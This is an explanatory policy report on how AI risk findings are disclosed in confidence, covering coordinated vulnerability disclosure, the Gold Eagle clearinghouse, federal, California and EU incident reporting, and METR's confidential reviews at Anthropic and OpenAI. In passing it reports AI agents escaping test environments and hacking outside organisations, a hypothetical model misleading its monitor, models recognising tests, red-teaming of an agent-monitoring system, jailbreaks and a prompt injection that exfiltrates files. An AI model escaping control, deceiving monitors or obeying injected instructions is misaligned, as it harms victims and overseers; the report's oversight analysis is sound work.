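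Rivals could also check Heron's virology evaluation. The Forum suggests that developers might share private test sets through trusted networks, including its own. Kestrel's developer could run the 200 questions on Kestrel and ask its own virologists to review the answer key. If they found that ten of the 140 Heron answers marked correct were wrong, Heron's score would fall from 70% to 65%. Kestrel's developer could not tell whether better elicitation would raise that score, because that would require a version of Heron without safeguards. As the Forum describes it, the agreement covers information but not access to one another's models. CAISI and UK AISI can get that access.

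The correction might also stay between the two firms. None of the nine permitted uses mentions publishing a rebuttal, and the Forum describes the exchange as confidential. Heron's developer could publish the lower score itself, or at least mention that another laboratory disputed the first one. The Forum's list of items for public reports includes a study's limitations, but not disagreement from another developer.

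## Software flaws and AI incidents reported to government in confidence

A warning shared between members of the Frontier Model Forum may never become public. Computer security researchers use a method called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a software flaw privately tells the people who can repair it, gives them time to do so, and then normally publishes the details. In 2026 the US government built on this method to handle flaws that AI models find, and in October it asked developers for reports on AI agents that escape their controls. California and the European Union already require some reports of this kind.

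### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose Heron 200, the imaginary model from earlier, finds a flaw in software that hospitals use to store patient records. Heron's developer privately sends the software company a description of the flaw and a demonstration that it is real. The company confirms the problem, writes a patch and sends it to the hospitals. Heron's developer then publishes an advisory, usually with a number from a public catalogue of known flaws, and other specialists can examine the flaw and the patch.

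If the software company does nothing, whoever found the flaw can publish it anyway. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days to release a fix, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45. These deadlines put pressure on companies that would rather ignore an embarrassing report, and they mean that confidentiality delays outside checking without preventing it.

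In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) and four allied authorities published advice for software suppliers. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), the agencies told suppliers to avoid blanket nondisclosure agreements and silent fixes. A researcher bound by such an agreement could not warn anyone that a fix had failed, and customers who never hear of a fix may not install it. The agencies also wanted suppliers to promise not to treat good-faith research as illegal hacking.

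Reporting in confidence also depends on someone responding. That spring a researcher found CISA's own cloud keys in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered, and the agency learned of the problem on 15 May, when a reporter asked about it. CISA later published a frank account of the failure. The researcher was free to go to a reporter, but most people who test AI models in confidence are not.

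### The Traffic Light Protocol

While a flaw is still secret, the people working on it need to know whom they may tell. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the sender gives it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
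| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share more widely must ask the sender first. The labels are a convention and carry no legal penalty unless a contract adds one. They are much easier to apply than a CUI marking because a private sender doesn't need to find a legal category that fits. For example, Heron's developer could mark its hazardous virology questions AMBER+STRICT and email them the same afternoon.

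Like a Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) marking, a label does not determine whether a document must be released under a public records request, and it can keep a recipient who finds a mistake from publishing the evidence.

### Why a publication date suits a bug better than a capability

Once the hospitals have installed the patch, the flaw is of little use to an attacker. Some hospitals will be slow to update, so publication still carries a risk, though it shrinks over time. A dangerous capability seldom has an equivalent repair. If Heron can explain how to grow a virus, its developer can strengthen the safeguards, but no patch can protect people from the virus. The transcripts would be as useful to a wrongdoer on day 91 as on day one. If Heron is a model that anyone can download, the developer cannot change the copies people already have.

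A developer can often block a particular jailbreak, and a disclosure deadline gives it a reason to do so quickly. But if the same method works on other companies' models, one company's fix does not make it safe to publish.

Deadlines also work for software bugs because the person who finds a bug usually doesn't work for the company that has to fix it. Findings about Heron normally come from its developer, or from government testers working in confidence, so no independent person is waiting to publish them. A publication date would still be reasonable for the harmless parts of an evaluation, such as the score, while the developer withheld the transcripts until something changed, such as a vaccine becoming available.

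### Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which also set up confidential reviews of the AI models strongest at hacking, required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, started in July 2026. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Companies take part voluntarily.

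The clearinghouse exists because AI models can find flaws faster than people can repair them. Suppose five developers each point a model at the same widely used program, and every model finds the same 40 flaws. Without coordination, the volunteers who maintain the program would receive 200 reports, some of them possibly false alarms. Gold Eagle handles such a flood in stages:

1. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure send in the flaws that their models have found.
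2. Gold Eagle checks that each flaw is real and merges the duplicates.
3. It notifies the makers of the software through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure.
4. It gives software makers, federal agencies and infrastructure operators the validated details and tells them which repairs are most urgent.

Ranking the repairs may be the most useful part. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told a security conference in August that defenders needed "ruthless prioritization". People who find flaws in the traditional way should keep using VINCE directly, and a company under attack should still use the existing incident-reporting channels.

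This system checks vulnerability reports fairly well. Government staff try to confirm each report, and then the software's maker, which has every reason to object to a false alarm, can test it too. Officials can also learn about the models from these reports. If Heron's developer reports 300 serious flaws in a week, officials learn a good deal about Heron's hacking ability. Outsiders cannot check what officials conclude, because the order does not require Gold Eagle to publish anything about the models.

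The terms on which companies take part are also undisclosed, although Protect Democracy sued for them. CISA presumably handles flaws reported through VINCE under its usual disclosure practice, but the order, as printed in the Federal Register, sets no date for publishing them. It also contains no rule on whether the NSA, which the Treasury had to consult, may use a reported flaw against foreign computers before the software's maker fixes it. A company deciding whether to join, and its customers, would want to know this.

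### What the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects

Companies that report flaws rely heavily on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In a July letter, several industry associations said the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depended on the law's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Of 2015 Lapses* describes the Act's main protections. A company that follows the Act's rules is protected from lawsuits over sharing information. Competitors may exchange covered information without breaking antitrust law. Information that a company gives to the federal government is exempt from disclosure under FOIA and similar state laws, and the Act restricts how regulators may use it. Sharing is voluntary, and recipients have no duty to act on what they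 learn. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), also from Wiley Rein, adds that sharing does not waive the confidentiality of a company's dealings with its lawyers.

Congress has repeatedly extended the Act for short periods. It expired on 30 September 2025 and Congress renewed it later that year. It lapsed again at the end of January 2026, and in February Congress renewed it retroactively until 30 September 2026. Congress has since passed another extension, which lasts until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but in early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a longer renewal over free speech concerns.

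Information that a company shared while the Act was in force stays protected if the Act later expires, but it is uncertain whether reports made after expiry would be protected. A company therefore has an obvious reason to report a serious flaw found on 10 December that same day, but may need to consult its lawyers before reporting one found on 12 December.

The Act is also narrower than a developer might hope, covering only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that the February extension left the Act's definitions unchanged. They require a threat to involve an unauthorised effort to harm a computer system or the information on it. Five possible findings about Heron show how much this leaves out.

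| Finding | Does the Act probably cover it? |
|---|---|
| Heron discovers a flaw in hospital software | Yes, as a security vulnerability |
| A hidden instruction on a web page makes Heron send a customer's files to a thief | Yes, as a way of attacking a computer system |
| A jailbreak gets Heron to explain how to grow a virus | Doubtful, because no computer or data is under attack |
| Heron misleads the software that monitors it but touches no other system | Doubtful, unless this counts as defeating a security control |
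| Heron outscores working virologists | No |

A lawyer could argue that the Act covers the jailbreak because Heron's safeguards are security controls. But the Act defines security controls as protections for a system and its information, and Heron's safeguards protect people from a disease. The House bill would add a definition of AI and address AI used strictly for cybersecurity, which would not obviously help. The developer could still give its virology results to CAISI and rely on the FOIA exemption for confidential commercial information. However, it would not have the 2015 Act's antitrust and liability protections, so the findings least likely to be patched also have the weakest legal protection.

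### The October 2026 practices for AI control incidents

On 16 October 2026 the government asked developers to report a different kind of event. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, wrote NIST's part. Both names use "super intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to say it instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The document is marked TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may share it.

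*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the recommendations followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident does not have to involve hacking or affect anyone outside the company, so an unauthorised payment could count. A near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

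If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies count the agent's actions as instructed, so the event is not a control incident, though it may well be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Test results also fall outside the definition, so Heron's developer could follow all ten practices without ever reporting that Heron outscores virologists.

The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the fullest account of the last three practices, which concern reporting. Developers should tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff. They should also make any reports the law requires. Beyond those, the agencies ask developers to voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA. These reports should focus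 on what the agent did without permission and why, because a description of the damaged system alone would not help other developers prevent a repeat.

The final practice in the voluntary guidance is to share details with the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible" (The Vanguard USA). This puts more emphasis on publication than most of the other confidential channels do, but the developer decides what is appropriate. Voluntary guidance cannot create an exemption from FOIA. A developer that reports an agent's break-in may be able to use the 2015 Act to keep its report exempt, but one that reports an agent's unauthorised payment would probably have to claim that its report was confidential commercial information. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* mentions that CISA can protect some voluntary incident reports under a separate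 programme for critical infrastructure, but the new AI reports go to CAISI and the NSA.

Few developers have a federal duty to report for now. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but the final rule was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). Until officials publish the rule, nobody can be sure which companies it will cover.

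A co-founder of the security company Mitiga complained in an opinion piece that the document was written for AI laboratories and left their victims exposed (TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*). By his account, four laboratories had disclosed roughly 30 cases since July, and about half had reached an outside party. He wrote that OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about one breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm another. The complaint is partly unfair, because the document's eighth practice is about notifying victims. But the advice is voluntary, so a developer that waits 84 days faces no penalty under it.

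Victims may also be the best available check on a developer's report. An agent can tamper with records in its own test environment, and the developer chooses which transcripts to share, but the organisation that the agent broke into has its own logs. If Heron's developer reports that an agent looked at one file and the victim's logs show 400, the victim can say so publicly unless it has signed an agreement not to. This check works better when victims are notified early, because many organisations delete old logs.

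NIST plans further work on how companies should share technical evidence about AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Compulsory reports in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets out the details for companies that sign it. Meta declined to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

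| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a first report | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Who reads it | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
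| What protects it | Exemption from the state's public records law | Officials' duty of confidentiality under Article 78 of the Act |
| What the public gets | A yearly summary from the state, without names | A shortened version of the developer's risk report, in some cases |

California's definition of an incident is fairly narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that broke into another company's servers but injured nobody might therefore not qualify. The European code's category for serious cybersecurity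 breaches fits such a case better.

California's legal protection is stronger than the EU's in one respect. Its public records exemption for these reports is absolute, whereas the general EU rules on access to documents let an overriding public interest defeat a claim of commercial confidentiality. But California officials may forward an incident report to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The state exemption would not bind the federal agency, which would need a FOIA exemption to withhold the report.

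Both systems also collect findings about models that have not caused an incident. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Only staff who need these summaries may see them. The law does not let the office test a model, so it must largely rely on the developer's description. However, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

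The AI Office gets more information. A developer that has signed the code sends it a full report on each new model's risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. If Heron's developer had marked ten of 200 virology answers wrongly, five examples would have only about a 23% chance of including any of them. But the AI Office can ask for more examples, and under the Act the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

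The public sees much less. Companies that sign the European code publish a summary of the risk report only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Neither law requires officials to announce that they disagree with a developer's conclusion.

California's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. The state has to combine the incidents and leave out the developers' names, but so few companies are large enough to report that keeping them anonymous will be hard. If only two incidents occur in a year and newspapers have already covered one, readers could probably guess who was responsible for the other, so officials may feel obliged to say very little about either. They could still publish how many reports arrived on time and how many they sent back with questions.

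## Outside reviewers under confidentiality, and how far they replace open peer review

Officials in California must largely rely on what a developer tells them about the risks of its models. Some developers let private experts check their safety claims from the inside, under nondisclosure agreements. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done this at Anthropic and OpenAI and has published many of the terms it agreed to. Its staff read far more than an ordinary journal referee would, but each company chose to give them access and kept some control over what they could publish.

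### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting in ways nobody intended. For its first review of one of these reports, in October 2025, METR (2025) interviewed key employees and received written answers to questions. It also received internal documents, including the unredacted report and a draft critique by a team inside Anthropic.

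The next review, of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, went as follows, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026):

1. On 11 February 2026 Anthropic gave a small METR team its draft report, including the passages it proposed to redact.
2. The team asked for more information on over two dozen points, mostly through a shared chat channel and comments on the document.
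3. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised its report and returned it on 3 March.
4. METR updated its review and submitted it the next day for Anthropic's approval. It published the review on 12 March.

Anthropic decided what to redact from its own report, and METR commented publicly on those decisions. Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found the labels broadly fair, though one of the four "intellectual property" passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR thought publishing any of the five passages would have put Anthropic at some disadvantage and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, but that part of one passage could have been published with little harm.

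This helped readers, who otherwise could not have known whether the missing passages contained decisive evidence. But Anthropic had also privately told METR things that were not in the report at all, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published them.

Some of that information changed METR's opinion. METR downgraded a "significant" issue to a minor one, partly because Anthropic explained that an automated check had failed to run on 4% of its training tasks and that people had looked over the ones it missed. Anthropic also disclosed that one published experiment had problems with its method and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about mistakes in other experiments. METR reported both disclosures in its review, which is how the public learned of them.

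METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible", but it published serious criticisms of Anthropic's reasoning. It suspected that the model sometimes recognised tests as tests, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring. It also thought Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have pressured them.

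The nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic redact or veto METR's review. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR made only one change for confidentiality, rewording a minor point about how the model's training had changed. METR was allowed to say throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR still wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

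In May METR reviewed the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's next risk report. METR had no specific redactions to assess, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) again drew on nonpublic evidence, including the five passages from the earlier report. A report without redactions can therefore still rest on evidence its readers have not seen. METR (2026) published the original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can follow how its opinion changed. According to its list of publications, METR had also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report by early November.

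### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the researchers had seven questions to answer about a period that OpenAI defined. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the attackers had got, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. A company deciding whether to trust OpenAI's agents would probably want those answers most.

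The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They also had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

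OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotes in the public version, and the authors paraphrased some of the others, marking each paraphrase. They also stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. They had not seen OpenAI's own report on the incident before it came out, so their work does not verify it.

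*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* admits in a footnote that METR relies on good relationships with developers, and that a report like this one might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although the authors stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

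Another exercise at OpenAI, which overlapped with this one, had even stricter terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and they found several. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary too, and this time the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

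### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, and his company committed to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment. These "embedded evaluators" would have access similar to an employee's. They could watch training, talk to staff and study how the company builds and uses its models. Earlier testers had mostly received a finished model shortly before its release.

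Critics pointed out that the arrangement was voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that the companies kept considerable control over what evaluators could see, which risks they investigated and what they told the public. A company could also end the arrangement. METR had already run a pilot in which companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the pilot's design did not provide "robust accountability".

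The companies, for their part, worried mainly that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic then became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. According to the Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic was setting up three tiers of access, with only METR in the highest. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

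| Evaluator | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors see them | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; narrow redactions that METR may publicly dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
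| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour, over four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to, and can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, over six weeks | OpenAI approves its staff and may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

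METR's terms at Anthropic have improved greatly since March, when Anthropic could veto METR's findings. METR may now publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. In UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, the company compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. But those inspectors have legal authority, so a bank cannot remove them after an unwelcome report, whereas Anthropic has announced nothing that would stop it from ending METR's access.

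OpenAI's agreements drew more criticism. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which could mislead readers. If it found that an unreleased model deceived its testers far more often than the released one, its public report could describe only the released one. The full findings would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. Transluce promised to report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

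Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could approve reviewers and choose which staff they met. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal chat messages. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story, OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

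In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but argued that it did not meet Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access to source code, training data and discussions with researchers "based on what each evaluation needs". Someone has to decide what each evaluation needs, and in Transluce's pilot OpenAI does.

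Both companies could address the fear that an assessment might be ended quietly by adding a clause. If either side ended an assessment early, the evaluator would be free to announce that it had ended and at whose request. This would reveal no trade secrets.

### Whether a few chosen experts can find the errors

The general case for confidential review is that a few well-chosen experts can find the important errors and are free to report them, and that other people can rely on their reports. If so, the public gets most of the benefits of open peer review without seeing the dangerous material.

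METR's record gives some support to the claim about finding errors. Two people found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system in three weeks, and METR's questions about Opus 4.6 revealed a flawed experiment that readers of the published report could not have detected.

How much reviewers find depends heavily on what they can see. On their first visit to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. A broader search later added most of the 1,300 transcripts. They substantially revised their report as a result, and learned on the third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published a less accurate account without knowing it.

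METR thinks investigators conducting a thorough inquiry should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Most outside evaluators get much less access and time. The EU's code of practice expects developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not say what that means in practice.

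A small team with complete access may still be unable to read all the material itself. Many of the OpenAI transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so the three researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. The agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and the researchers expected that other mistakes remained. One agent missed a large amount of data in an early draft of a chart.

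Open review can draw on many more readers. Suppose the report on Heron 200, the imaginary model from earlier, contains a statistical mistake that each competent reader has a 5% chance of noticing, independently of the others. Three confidential reviewers have about a 14% chance of catching it, while 100 outside readers have a 99% chance. Now suppose the mistake is in the marking of Heron's answers and shows up only in the transcripts, which outside readers can't see. If each confidential reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing it, the three together have an 88% chance, while the outside readers have no chance. A developer should therefore publish everything harmless and save its reviewers' time for what it can't safely publish.

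Adding reviewers would help with both kinds of mistake, but it would also increase the risk of a leak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public-facing systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached, but developers will consider such incidents when deciding how many organisations to admit.

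### Whether reviewers are free to report what they find

METR published its disagreements with Anthropic while Anthropic still had a veto, so a veto does not always stop criticism. But the footnote in the OpenAI report shows a subtler pressure, because the authors did not need a threat from OpenAI to think about whether companies would invite outsiders again.

Money creates a similar problem. METR and Transluce do not take payment from the companies for these assessments, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator, however, was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic would fund Accenture's work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.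 A firm with a large contract at stake has more to lose from a damaging report than a charity with its own donors, though the charity can still lose its access.

Independent testers who use the public version of a model have signed no nondisclosure agreement and can publish what they like. But looking for dangerous behaviour may break the developer's terms of service, and the developer could then close their accounts or sue them. Speakers at a workshop in October 2024 called for "safe harbors", legal and technical protections for people who test AI systems in good faith. One of them, Rumman Chowdhury, criticised how companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that software security already had better legal protection and reporting systems for outside testers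 than AI did.

A safe harbour would make confidential reviewers less necessary for some questions, such as whether a released model's safeguards are easy to get past. It would not give a university researcher Heron's transcripts or a version of the model without safeguards, and it would not release an embedded evaluator from a contract. An evaluator who found an urgent danger could report it outside the company only if the contract allowed it. Transluce's published process for disputes ends with the board committee.

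The timing of publication also affects a reviewer's freedom. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for such disclosure periods. A fixed deadline, like those used for software flaws, would stop the company from delaying publication indefinitely.

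### Whether readers can rely on their word

Readers of a confidential review cannot rerun it, so they have to judge the reviewers. Reviewers can help by saying who paid them, what they could not see and what the company removed from the review. METR discloses most of this. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make assessments easier to compare.

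Some of the reviewer's judgement is still hidden from the public. In its pilot with several companies, METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was subjective. In the Opus 4.6 review, it dropped some criticisms after private correspondence and did not always publish the explanation that had satisfied it. Other experts might have accepted the unpublished explanations too, but they could not assess them.

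A second reviewer with separate access would make the first reviewer's findings easier to trust, particularly if the two had different funders and methods. METR and Redwood are separate organisations, but they worked together on both OpenAI exercises, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two teams working independently.

METR relied partly on public experience with Opus 4.6. It wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about the model if the public had not already been using it for weeks without major incidents. That use by thousands of people was in effect a test that no small team could run. When only the developer's staff can use a model, reviewers lack that evidence, so the conclusion has to depend more on confidential review than it did in March.

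### Whether closed safety research holds others back

Confidential findings can improve one company's safety while leaving others to make the same mistakes. Other developers also monitor their agents, and their systems might have some of the weaknesses described in OpenAI's 61-page report. A university group designing a better monitor would have only the summary. It could spend months finding a flaw METR already knew about, or build on a method METR had shown to be unreliable. METR had also tested Anthropic's monitoring in March, so its staff have learned from two companies' mistakes, but the nondisclosure agreements limit how much they can share. Over time this concentrates expertise in a few organisations that developers trust.

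Defenders of confidential review, including CAISI's testing, usually reply that the alternative is often no result at all. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, and the public learned that they had existed, which is better than if the exercise had not happened.

This reply is persuasive about the details of an unfixed flaw, but companies may ask for more secrecy than they need. Anthropic wanted a veto over METR's review in March and gave it up in October, and METR gained more access in the meantime. Public pressure after the summer's incidents may explain much of the change, but the change still shows that Anthropic could accept less control than it first requested. Evaluators negotiating with other companies can now cite the October terms.

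Sharing details of a weakness more widely after it is fixed, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests, would reduce how much other researchers lose when findings are kept confidential. Reviewers and the company could agree on the terms for sharing before the work starts, when the company does not yet know how embarrassing the findings will be.

### How long withholding may matter

Keeping a dangerous detail secret is less useful if wrongdoers can soon get the same help elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and whose safeguards a skilled user can remove. Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones overall, and four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. CAISI estimated a longer lag, about eight months, for DeepSeek V4, so the estimated lag depends on which models and tests are used.

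These figures measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones on tests, not how quickly a particular finding spreads. If an open-weight model matched Heron's score of 140 correct answers about failed virology experiments after four months, someone could download it and ask similar questions, and Heron's transcripts would be much less valuable to that person. But the two models could get different questions right. If the open model failed on the 20 most dangerous questions that Heron answered correctly, keeping Heron's answers to them secret would still matter.

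The lag is an even worse guide for other kinds of findings. An elicitation technique could reach a rival within a week if an employee changes jobs, or nobody else might think of it for years. A jailbreak that works only on Heron loses most of its value to an attacker once Heron's developer blocks it, however far behind the open models are.

Secrecy may also lengthen the lag, since open developers would probably catch up faster if closed developers published every technique that improved their models' performance. The four-month figure therefore doesn't show that secrecy is pointless, because the lag might have been two months without it.

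Four months is still long enough for some useful work. METR's Opus 4.6 review took 29 days from the first draft to publication, and Transluce's pilot is due to take six weeks. While reviewers checked Heron's results, its developer could strengthen the safeguards and warn companies that make DNA to order so they could screen for the relevant sequences. The developer could also run the withheld questions on each major open-weight model as it appeared. Once a freely available model answered a question correctly, hiding Heron's answer to it would protect very little.
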